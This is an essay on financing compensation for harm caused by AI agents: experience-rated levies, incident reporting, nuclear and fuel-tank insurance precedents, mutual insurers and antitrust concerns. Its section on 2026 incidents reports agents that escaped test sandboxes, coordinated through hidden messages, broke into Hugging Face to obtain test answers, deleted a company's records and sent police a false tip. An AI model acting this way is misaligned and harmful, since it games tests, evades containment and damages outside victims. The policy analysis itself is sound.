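The right credibility depends mostly on how many incidents the fund would expect to see during the period. Suppose the fund's experts think that a developer will cause one catastrophe every 50 years on average, or 2 percent a year. Actuaries often assume that accidents arrive at random around a steady average, which gives the number of accidents a Poisson distribution. They describe their doubt about that average with another curve, the gamma distribution, whose shape parameter measures how sure they are. With a shape of 1, the fund treats its estimate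 as if it had watched the developer for 50 years and seen one catastrophe. New evidence simply adds to those two numbers:

estimated catastrophes a year = (1 + catastrophes seen) / (50 + years watched)

After five years without a catastrophe, the estimate is 1/55, or 1.8 percent. With one catastrophe in those five years, it is 2/55, or 3.6 percent.

A clean record therefore earns a developer very little discount. For a $100 billion catastrophe, five clean years lower the developer's expected harm from $2 billion a year to $1.8 billion. Dangerous developers would often earn the same discount, since one with a true risk of 10 percent a year has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe.

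The increase after a catastrophe is much larger but comes too late. D has $40 billion and would be bankrupt after its grid failure, so the fund couldn't collect a higher charge from it. The accident would also be evidence about A, B and C, whose agents may have similar weaknesses, so the fund should raise its estimates for them too.

Small incidents are different because there are more of them. The credibility in this model is:

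*Z* = expected number of incidents / (expected number of incidents + shape)

A developer that expects 20 small incidents a year has a credibility of 20/21, or about 95 percent, after a single year. A developer that expects 0.02 catastrophes a year has a credibility of 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent, after five years.

These figures depend on the shape, which should be higher if the fund already has good risk scores, because developers should then differ less from their expected claims. With a shape of 10, the 20 small incidents get a weight of 67 percent instead of 95 percent. With the same shape, five clean years would lower the catastrophe estimate only from 2.0 to 1.98 percent.

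A developer's claims record also goes out of date faster than an employer's. Workers' compensation ratings normally use three years of claims and leave out the most recent year. A factory may change little in that time, but a developer may have withdrawn every model that caused the claims. The fund could keep a separate record for each model, as it does for risk scores, and let a new model start with part of its predecessor's record.

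### The incidents of 2026

Frontier developers are already starting to build a record. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran with reduced safeguards and were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online, left messages for one another in a shared software store, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

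OpenAI gives several causes. Training had reinforced some kinds of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on a task. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company announced its part in the breach on 21 July. Neither company appears to have published the cost. A fund would have had to estimate it from Hugging Face's spending on investigators, new credentials and repairs, and wouldn't have known whom to charge for the first five days after the report.

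The number of incidents in a developer's record depends on who counts them, as the breaches by Anthropic's models described earlier show. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, treats the three breaches that Anthropic announced in July as one event. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists them separately. Anthropic found a fourth breach in August, and Anthropic (2026) counts seven test runs across the four. Anthropic's rating could therefore be based on one, three, four or seven incidents.

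The severity of the breaches is also uncertain. In July Anthropic said it had found no evidence of lasting harm, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Yet one model had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and another had deleted a real company's records. Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. It first called the breaches closer to operational failures, because a misunderstanding with its testing contractor, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. It later judged that the models had also been reckless and had ignored good evidence that their targets were real. A fund that adjusted its levy for blame would have had to recalculate Anthropic's contribution.

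Two of the three organisations in the July announcement didn't know about the breach until Anthropic told them. Without that notice, they couldn't have filed a claim, so a record built only from victims' claims would have left them out.

In October Anthropic reported more incidents, including two in which its models had filled in forms on public websites. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026) reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic 81 days later and found that their website had marked it as spam. In the other, a model sent the State Department 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, according to Curi, Caputo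 and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

| Incident | When it happened | When the victim learned the source | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | July | No public figure |
| Claude models break into outside organisations | January and later | July onward, from Anthropic | No lasting harm found in the first three |
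| Claude sends a false murder tip | 18 July | 7 October, from Anthropic | None known |
| Claude sends 20 visa applications | May and August | 8 October, from Anthropic | None known |

Most of these incidents would add almost nothing to a claims record because nobody lost much money, but they are the best evidence so far of how often agents do things their developers did not intend.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known harm outside the companies, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. That figure partly reflects how much the companies test. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5 percent of runs of a test that it could not otherwise pass. At that rate, doubling the number of runs from 100,000 to 200,000 would raise the number of attempts from 1,500 to 3,000 without making the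 model more dangerous. The fund should therefore use the failure rate for incidents inside a test, and use the number of incidents only for those that reach the outside world.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

If minor incidents predict catastrophes, the fund can use the plentiful records of minor incidents to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers concluded that fewer minor accidents would mean fewer disasters.

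In 2005 an explosion at the oil company BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An inquiry led by James Baker, the former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken a good record on personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were under control. Measures that reduce personal injuries, such as handrails and hard hats, have no effect on the pressure in a tank of fuel.

A chatbot's wrong medical advice is probably a poor guide to the chance that an agent shuts down a power grid. Incidents that follow the same path as the disaster should be a better guide. Such incidents preceded the breach of Hugging Face. In late May a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, and in early July heavy traffic from agents crashed a shared software store. The people who dealt with the crash didn't know what the other team had seen. They rebuilt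 the store, which wiped the messages, and within days the agents were communicating again.

Warnings are easy to find after a disaster, though. Of tens of thousands of incidents, the great majority led to nothing serious, and nobody has yet published a comparison of the kinds that did with the kinds that didn't.

Since 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated how close unusual events at American reactors came to damaging the core. It treats an event as a precursor if the chance of core damage was at least one in a million. An AI fund could do something similar. Suppose D's agent gets into a power company's control system, and the last safeguard stops it but would fail one time in 500. If the agent could otherwise have caused a $100 billion grid failure, the incident would count as $200 million of harm. A developer with several such incidents would pay more long before it caused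 a disaster. But reactor designs are well studied, whereas the one-in-500 figure would rest on an assessor's judgement.

### Keeping developers willing to report

Adjusting the levy to claims records depends on developers reporting incidents that only they can see. CSIS, which blames insurers' retreat partly on missing data, recommends a federal incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modeled on aviation's reporting system. It considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on.

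In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. People report because they lose nothing by it, and NASA can't punish them.

A levy based on those reports would remove that protection. If the database recorded incidents without naming the developers, the fund could use it to estimate how often agents cause damage across the industry, but not to decide whether D's record was worse than A's. If it named them and the fund used the names, developers would report less.

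At a credibility weight of 0.2, another $10 million of claims would raise D's levy by about $1.6 million, compared with about $5.9 million at full credibility. A higher weight gives D more reason to prevent incidents, but it also strengthens D's incentive to hide them by exactly the same amount.

Workers' compensation discounts minor claims, which gives employers less reason to hide them. Under the Washington Administrative Code, officials subtract up to $3,670 from any claim that involves no lost working time or lasting disability, which cuts the counted cost of such claims by about 70 percent on average. The state gives a different reason for the deduction, which is to avoid abrupt changes in employers' rates.

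Another answer is to make reporting compulsory. After Anthropic's October disclosure, a White House task force said that notifying the government of incidents was "not optional", though Curi and colleagues note that it named no penalty. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI had already argued in August that voluntary reports were insufficient and that officials needed the power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026). A duty to report works only if someone can check that developers comply. Representative Casar's office has had to ask Anthropic twice whether anyone noticed strange activity in its tests before 23 July.

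The fund could treat near misses differently from incidents that cause harm. A developer would pay for any incident that injured someone outside the company, whether or not it had reported the incident. A near miss would not affect the developer's claims record if the developer reported it promptly. If the fund learned of the near miss some other way, it would count the incident at its full estimated harm. The charge for near misses would then fall on developers that concealed them, and the fund would lose some accuracy but receive more reports.

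### Japan's additional charge

Japan has a simpler way of charging for past claims. In 1980, after the medicines thalidomide and clioquinol had disabled thousands of people, it set up a fund for patients who suffer serious side effects from drugs they used properly. Every drug company pays a general contribution that depends mainly on its sales. A company whose drug led to a payment owes an additional contribution.

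The AI fund could charge each developer a fifth of last year's claims against that developer and divide the rest of the $1 billion by volume and risk score. D would then owe $180 million, made up of $78 million for its $391 million of claims and $102 million as its general share. Experience rating with a credibility of 0.2 produces almost the same total. The additional charge is easier to explain than experience rating, since D could see what each accident had cost it. But D would also fight harder over each claim, because a successful challenge would save it a known amount.

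Under either method, the fund can charge only for claims it can trace to a developer, so the record-keeping incentives described earlier would have to apply here too.

### The levies after the adjustment

Suppose A's claims last year were half of what the fund expected, B's and C's were as expected, and D's were three times the expected amount. With a credibility of 0.2, the multipliers are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.4. They lower A's risk score from 0.8 to 0.72 and raise D's from 3.0 to 4.2. The adjusted volumes are 36, 30, 30 and 21, which add up to 117.

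A weight of 0.2 would suit D if its expected claims amounted to two or three separate accidents a year and the shape was 10, since 2.5/(2.5 + 10) is 0.2. A has more volume, so its record should count for more, as a large employer's does. If A's weight were 0.4, its levy would fall to $283 million instead of $308 million. Using 0.2 for every developer is a cautious choice for the first few years, while the fund is still working out how to count separate accidents.

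B and C had only average records, but each pays about $4 million less than before because total contributions are fixed and D now pays a larger share. The fund must also avoid charging D twice for the same accidents. If assessors raised D's risk score because of last year's claims, the fund should recalculate D's expected claims from the new score before comparing them with the actual ones.

The table shows each developer's levy, in millions of dollars, toward the $1 billion pot for ordinary claims as the fund adds each kind of evidence.

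| Basis of the levy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 250.0 | 250.0 | 250.0 | 250.0 |
| Volume | 500.0 | 300.0 | 150.0 | 50.0 |
| Volume and risk score | 347.8 | 260.9 | 260.9 | 130.4 |
| Volume, risk score and claims record | 307.7 | 256.4 | 256.4 | 179.5 |

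## Timing the payments and keeping the incentive to prevent harm

A yearly bill works well for the $1 billion pot of ordinary claims because the fund spends most of the money within the year, and the next bill can reflect any change in a developer's risk. A catastrophe such as D's $100 billion grid failure is harder to pay for. The fund must either save for decades beforehand or collect most of the money afterwards, when the developer responsible may be bankrupt.

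### Paying before or after a loss

Financial regulators face the same choice with the guarantee schemes that repay customers of failed banks and insurers. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes similar schemes for AI. These would compensate people who had little hope of winning a lawsuit, for example because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Anyone who accepted the money would give up the right to sue. The AI industry would pay the whole cost, through separate schemes for different sectors.

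Erdélyi and Erdélyi favour charging companies in advance and according to risk. The money is then ready when victims need it, taxpayers are less likely to have to help, and companies accept a risk-based charge more readily. They concede that such a fund may collect more than it needs, and that companies may take less care when the fund is full. Charging afterwards avoids collecting too much, but companies are then billed just when the industry is in trouble.

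They saw little need for later charges, even as a supplement, because in 2020 they considered a crisis big enough to empty an AI fund "a highly remote possibility", though they allowed that this could change. That view is harder to accept in late 2026, when insurers are excluding AI from their policies partly because they see no limit to the losses.

If D paid its $4 billion of expected harm every year, the fund would need 25 years to collect $100 billion, and there is a 64 percent chance that the grid would fail within that time. Collecting the whole sum at the start would be expensive. If developers could earn 15 percent a year on the money and the fund earned 4 percent on government bonds, the developers would lose $11 billion a year, more than the industry's entire expected harm.

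If the fund charges developers only after a loss, they pay nothing until one happens, but the charge misses D, the company that most needs a reason to be careful. D has no money left after the grid failure, so A, B and C would have to pay any later bill. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) describes the same weakness in fines for leaking underground fuel tanks, which small firms can escape by declaring bankruptcy. The paper finds that insurance can work where such fines fail.

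An advance charge can also work alongside lawsuits. Suppose victims can still sue D for everything it owns, and the fund covers only the $60 billion that D can't pay. The accident has a 1-in-25 chance of happening each year, so the expected cost of that shortfall is $2.4 billion a year. The table shows what the developers would save, in billions of dollars a year, if D bought the $2 billion safeguard that removes the danger.

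| Who pays the shortfall | D saves | A, B and C save together | Does D buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.6 | 0 | No |
| A, B and C, after the accident | 1.6 | 2.4 | Only if they help to pay for it |
| D, through a yearly charge in advance | 4.0 | 0 | Yes |

The advance charge doesn't have to be accurate to change D's decision. The safeguard would already save D $1.6 billion a year in expected damages, so D needs only another $0.4 billion a year to justify it. Any official estimate of the danger above 1 in 150 a year would provide that, even though the true figure is 1 in 25. A levy that replaced lawsuits would need an estimate much closer to the true figure.

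But the charge would not fill the fund in time. If the grid failed after five years, D would have paid in only $12 billion, and the other $48 billion would have to come from somewhere else.

### How American nuclear plants pay

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines insurance that companies buy in advance with payments they owe only after an accident. The first layer is the $500 million of private cover described earlier. The average premium for a site was about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

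The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme would pay the second layer, an equal charge of up to about $158 million per reactor called a retrospective premium. With a possible 5 percent surcharge, the two layers can provide about $16.3 billion. One of the 95 reactors, at San Onofre in California, no longer operates but is still in the pool. An AI fund would need a similar rule to stop developers from avoiding later charges by leaving the business.

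Beyond that limit the owners owe nothing, and Congress decides whether to pay the rest. Critics call the limit an unjustified subsidy. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, reportedly caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion.

The second layer gives an owner little financial reason to run its own reactor well. Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $10 billion of harm. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of the 95 reactors owe $100 million for each one. The company responsible pays the same as every other owner, 1 percent of the harm. The premium for the first layer varies with an engineering rating, but it is $1.5 million a year, and even double that would be a small expense for a nuclear plant.

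Nobody has ever paid a retrospective premium. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover available. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and advanced living expenses to evacuated families. This supports Erdélyi and Erdélyi's point about having money in place before harm occurs.

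It also makes the nuclear industry's peer inspections weaker evidence for shared bills than they might seem. The industry founded its inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, within a year of Three Mile Island, although no company had paid for another's accident. Owners had more to fear from losing public support and from stricter regulation. The inspectors are linked to insurance mainly through the owners' property cover. Each site must carry at least $1.06 billion of it, and the only seller is a mutual insurer, which its customers own.

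The second layer would also pay slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, owners owe at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full premium would take more than six years.

An AI fund would have a harder time raising the money, because it would spread the bill over three developers rather than 95 reactors. Under the split by expected harm, A owes $10 billion, B $30 billion and C $20 billion for D's unpaid damages. C's bill is larger than its yearly sales of $15 billion. If the law capped payments at 10 percent of sales a year, A would finish paying in just over two years, B in ten and C in more than thirteen. The fund would collect only $9 billion in the first year. The government could lend the fund the rest so that victims didn't have to wait, and the developers could repay the loan.

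### Charging rivals only for the shortfall

Friedman would cover the entire catastrophe with payments collected afterward. Under his proposal, shared residual liability, rivals pay only what the responsible developer can't. He takes the idea from American state guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers pay the claims that a failed insurer can't.

The obvious danger is moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the rivals owe nothing until D has spent all it can, so D can't use their money to protect its own.

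This prevents the scheme from making D more careless but gives D no new reason to be careful, because D loses its $40 billion with or without the scheme and the safeguard still saves it only $1.6 billion a year. Any improvement has to come from pressure by the other three, which would save $0.4 billion (A), $1.2 billion (B) and $0.8 billion (C) if D bought the safeguard. Friedman expects shared exposure to make rivals monitor and discipline one another. B could pay D's $0.4 billion shortfall and still gain $0.8 billion.

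In practice, each of the three might wait for another to pay. D could also demand far more than $0.4 billion, since its safeguard is worth $2.4 billion to its rivals. A developer that expected its rivals to pay for its safeguards would have a reason to delay buying them itself. B would also need to know how dangerous D's agents are to make a sensible offer, and D has strong reasons to keep that from a competitor.

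Sharing safety tools seems a more realistic benefit. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman argues that developers would want to give one another methods for keeping models under control, because their own expected bills would fall whenever a rival became safer. A fixed pot, as described earlier, discourages such sharing.

The exhaustion threshold has a drawback that Friedman takes seriously. The company that has to fail might be close to a major safety breakthrough, or the best placed to prevent further harm. A less careful company or a foreign competitor might then buy its models and hire its staff. He suggests four alternatives:

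- The rivals start paying once the damages pass a fixed sum.
- They start paying once the damages pass a set percentage of what the responsible company could afford.
- A government authority decides when they should pay.
- The company must normally exhaust its money first, but the law allows exceptions.

Each of these weakens D's incentive to prevent harm. If the rivals took over payment after the first $20 billion, D's expected bill would fall from $1.6 billion a year to $0.8 billion. Leaving the decision to an authority could weaken the incentive more, because the most important developers would expect the authority to rescue them. To limit this effect, Friedman would charge rivals according to risk, deny government grants and legal protections to companies that trigger the scheme, or treat the rivals' payments as loans that the responsible company must repay.

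The loan is the best of these ideas because D would stay in business and still bear the cost, as long as it earned enough to repay. But even without a loan, financial failure need not close a company's laboratories. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. The Californian utility PG&E kept supplying electricity while it did this in 2019 and 2020, after wildfires left it with enormous liabilities. D's safety researchers could likewise keep their jobs even if its shareholders lost everything. The exhaustion threshold should therefore remain the rule, and any sale of dangerous models should require approval from a court or regulator.

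### Making each developer bear the first part of its loss

An own-loss layer is the part of a loss that the responsible developer must pay before the fund or rival developers contribute. Friedman's threshold is the largest possible layer, but a smaller one can still give the developer a strong incentive to prevent harm.

Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. The precaution is well worth buying because it prevents $100 million of expected harm. But if the developer bears a quarter of any loss and the industry bears the rest, the precaution saves the developer only $25 million on average, so the developer doesn't buy it. If the developer instead bears the first $4 billion alone and a quarter of the remaining $6 billion, an accident costs it $5.5 billion. The developer then buys the precaution because the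 expected saving rises to $55 million.

In general, if the harm is *H*, the own-loss layer is *L*, the developer's share of the rest is *s*, and the precaution lowers the probability by *p*, the saving is:

*p* × [*L* + *s* × (*H* − *L*)]

| Own-loss layer ($bn) | Developer's total loss ($bn) | Saving from the precaution ($m) | Buys it for $30m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 25 | No |
| 1 | 3.25 | 32.5 | Yes |
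| 4 | 5.5 | 55 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | Yes |

A layer of about $670 million would be just enough here. A $90 million precaution would also be worth buying, but the developer would buy it only if the layer were about $8.7 billion.

All this assumes the developer can pay. If it has only $2 billion, the accident can't cost it more than that, so the precaution saves it only $20 million and it wouldn't take the precaution under any rule in the table. The law could require it to hold a bank guarantee for the rest of its layer. A bank that might have to pay $2 billion would charge for the risk and have a reason to ask what precautions the developer takes.

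Shipowners' insurance clubs divide losses into layers too. According to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026), 12 clubs insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. A club bears the first $10 million of a claim, all 12 share the next part, and together they buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. Afroze proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which each sector's pool would bear the first $50 million, all the pools would share losses from $50 million to $500 million, and reinsurers would pay above that.

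Afroze thinks pool members encourage one another to prevent losses because they all pay. That may be true of the other members, but the company responsible for a loss has less to lose when others share it, as the $25 million example illustrates. In these AI pools, even the first layer is paid by the pool rather than by the company that caused the harm. Afroze partly addresses this by letting a pool recover money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the failure. An own-loss layer would be simpler because nobody would have to prove negligence.

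### An insurer that the developers own

Companies that pay for one another's accidents need someone to check how careful the others are. In September 2026, Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist proposed that a mutual insurer do this. They argue that courts are too slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would have developers' money at stake and would pool their safety research.

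Trout, Dattani and Kvist have a business interest in the idea. According to the biographies in their piece, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Dattani and Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and Trout was consulting for it. AIUC develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers, so it would probably gain if insurers took a larger role. Trout later joined AIUC as a research fellow. He writes that he had finished his own research on insurance by then and that the company did not fund it.

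Trout (2026) makes the fullest case for the mutual in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Without a mutual, Trout expects the largest developers to insure themselves through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can't do much to check the company that owns it, and it does nothing to coordinate the industry. Trout thinks a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. He suggests that if developers refused to form one, the government could require them to buy catastrophe cover and more or less force commercial insurers to provide it jointly.

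Independence is harder to achieve with only four members. If votes were proportional to contributions to the ordinary pot, A and B together would hold 56 percent of the votes. If each developer had one vote, any two could block a decision against either of them. D might vote to excuse C's rule-breaking in return for the same favour later. A mutual for frontier developers would therefore need a board where outsiders held most of the votes.

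Premiums, too, would have to reflect risk, and Trout and Friedman agree with Erdélyi and Erdélyi on this. An industry with thousands of small companies provides a better test of their view.

### What happened when Michigan priced fuel tanks by risk

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required petrol stations to prove they could pay for leaks from their underground tanks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund to help them. A station typically paid $100 a year per tank, and fuel taxes covered most of the funds' costs. The fee was the same for old, rusting tanks as for new tanks that couldn't rust.

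The Michigan and Illinois funds ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund running. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 station owners had to buy private insurance. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used this difference as a natural experiment, following about 236,000 tanks in the three states over 14 years.

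Private insurers charged by risk. One large insurer's yearly premium ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A previous leak added 10 to 20 percent. Choosing double walls cost an owner at most about $3,000 more but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, discounted at 5 percent a year, a saving the state funds didn't offer.

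After the change, the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20 percent compared with the other two states. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. They attribute the improvement to owners who closed or replaced their worst tanks before a leak occurred.

The main doubt is whether owners had fewer leaks or just reported fewer, since a reported leak raised their premiums. Large-scale hiding is unlikely because the federal penalty for not reporting a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, inspectors tested the ground when an owner removed a tank, and buyers normally tested a site before purchase. But only Michigan switched, so something else particular to that state could explain part of the result.

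The comparison also can't separate the effects of two changes, because Michigan moved from a state fund to private insurers at the same time as it moved from a flat fee to one based on risk. A state fund that charged by risk might have done as well, or it might not have enforced its own terms. Administrators of the state funds were reluctant to refuse payment to owners who broke the rules, because the polluted ground would still need cleaning. An AI fund will face the same pressure, since it can't refuse to pay victims just because D ignored its instructions. It should pay them and then charge D for the payments.

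This is some of the best evidence that a risk-based charge can prevent harm, but fuel tanks are unusually easy to score for risk. An insurer can look up a tank's age and number of walls, and engineers understand how steel rusts. Nobody has an equally reliable list of features for an AI model.

### The American terrorism programme

There is much less evidence on terrorism insurance. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited or dropped terrorism cover, and construction projects stalled because lenders often required it. Congress responded with the federal programme described earlier.

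The government charges insurers nothing in advance for sharing their largest losses. After an attack, it can recover money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. A building owner with guards and barriers would pay the same percentage as one without them. Insurers bear part of any loss, so they can still charge less to owners who take precautions. Nobody appears to have measured whether the programme has made owners more or less careful, and its yearly scenario exercises don't measure the effect of precautions.

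The economists Darius Lakdawalla and George Zanjani argued in 2005 that subsidised terrorism insurance may be useful because it discourages precautions. Guards at one building may only send terrorists to another. Similarly, if P improves its filters, fraudsters may switch to R. P's claims would then fall by more than total harm, so a levy based on P's own claims would reward P too much. For AI, the answer is to improve the weakest safeguards, and a charge on R encourages that.

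### Whether insurers reduce harm or only liability

An insurer that wants to pay less can hire engineers to prevent accidents or lawyers to defeat claims. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied insurance against cyberattacks, doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. In reply, Trout accepts that lawyers are sometimes the better investment for an insurer. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduced the company's legal risk, but it also meant the company learned less about how to prevent the next attack.

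Trout thinks insurance can still reduce harm when companies would otherwise take too little care. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, he weighs moral hazard against the extra care that an insurer's inspections and conditions can produce. The extra care is more likely to outweigh the moral hazard when a company can't pay for the damage it might do, or is racing its competitors. He therefore expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and less with faulty products, because customers already punish companies for those.

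He also argues that prices need not be precise. Even a premium based only on a developer's size and how widely customers used its models would discourage some risky activity. That is true, but such a premium, like a levy on volume, would not fall if the developer took more care.

Some of Trout's historical evidence suggests that insurers can estimate risk and help reduce it. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout judges that the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude. He also credits insurers' inspectors with helping to halve injury rates at American workplaces between 1926 and 1945, after the law had made employers clearly responsible. But machines and working conditions changed greatly in those years, so the fuel-tank study, which has a comparison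 group, is stronger evidence.

Both sides agree that insurers need help from the law. Weil and Arnold (2025) warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has nothing to insure. Trout wants developers to disclose more about their safeguards and to be liable for catastrophes regardless of fault, so that insurers gain nothing by hiding evidence of negligence.

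A compensation fund can achieve much of this by paying for harm regardless of fault. Developers would then stop arguing about who was careless, though they would still argue about whose model caused the harm.

Shared residual liability has a worse version of this problem. A, B and C owe $60 billion only if a court holds D liable for the grid failure. Before the accident they want D to be careful, but afterwards they want D to win in court, and they have experts who could help it. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable. A yearly charge on D's risk avoids this conflict because nobody has to win a lawsuit before D pays. If A, B and C owed money after an accident, they would still have a reason to defend D, so the fund's own investigators should decide what caused it.

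### When rivals police each other

A safety agreement between competitors can also break competition law. Suppose A and B use their votes in a mutual to require a test that takes six months and costs $200 million. The test might make models safer, but it might also drive C out of the market and let A and B raise their prices. An agreement to delay new models could do the same.

AI developers already face an accusation of this kind. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 15 September that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. Three days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, according to the Associated Press. The case doesn't concern an insurance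 scheme, but a mutual that told its members to hold back a model could face a similar lawsuit.

American courts usually weigh the benefits of cooperation on safety standards against the damage to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would pass this test, but he would still include an explicit antitrust exemption in the law creating his scheme. Afroze also considers some protection from antitrust claims essential for AI pools.

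Trout relies on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The protection doesn't extend to boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to insure D. The Act also protects only "the business of insurance", which courts have read narrowly. Setting premiums from shared claims data would probably qualify, but deciding when a member may release a model might not.

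A compulsory public fund avoids most of this risk, because the developers don't have to agree on anything when the law sets the levy and officials set the safety conditions. The fund could pass on a warning about a dangerous flaw without revealing its members' prices, customers or release dates.

The fund should inspect D with its own staff, and tell A only what it needs to look for the same flaw in its own models. This would lose some of the expertise that rivals' engineers could bring. Nuclear inspection teams include engineers from other power companies, who can spot problems that a full-time inspector might miss. But most of those companies sold electricity in separate regions, so a visiting engineer learned little that could win customers from the host. A's engineers would learn a great deal from visiting D that could help A compete with it.
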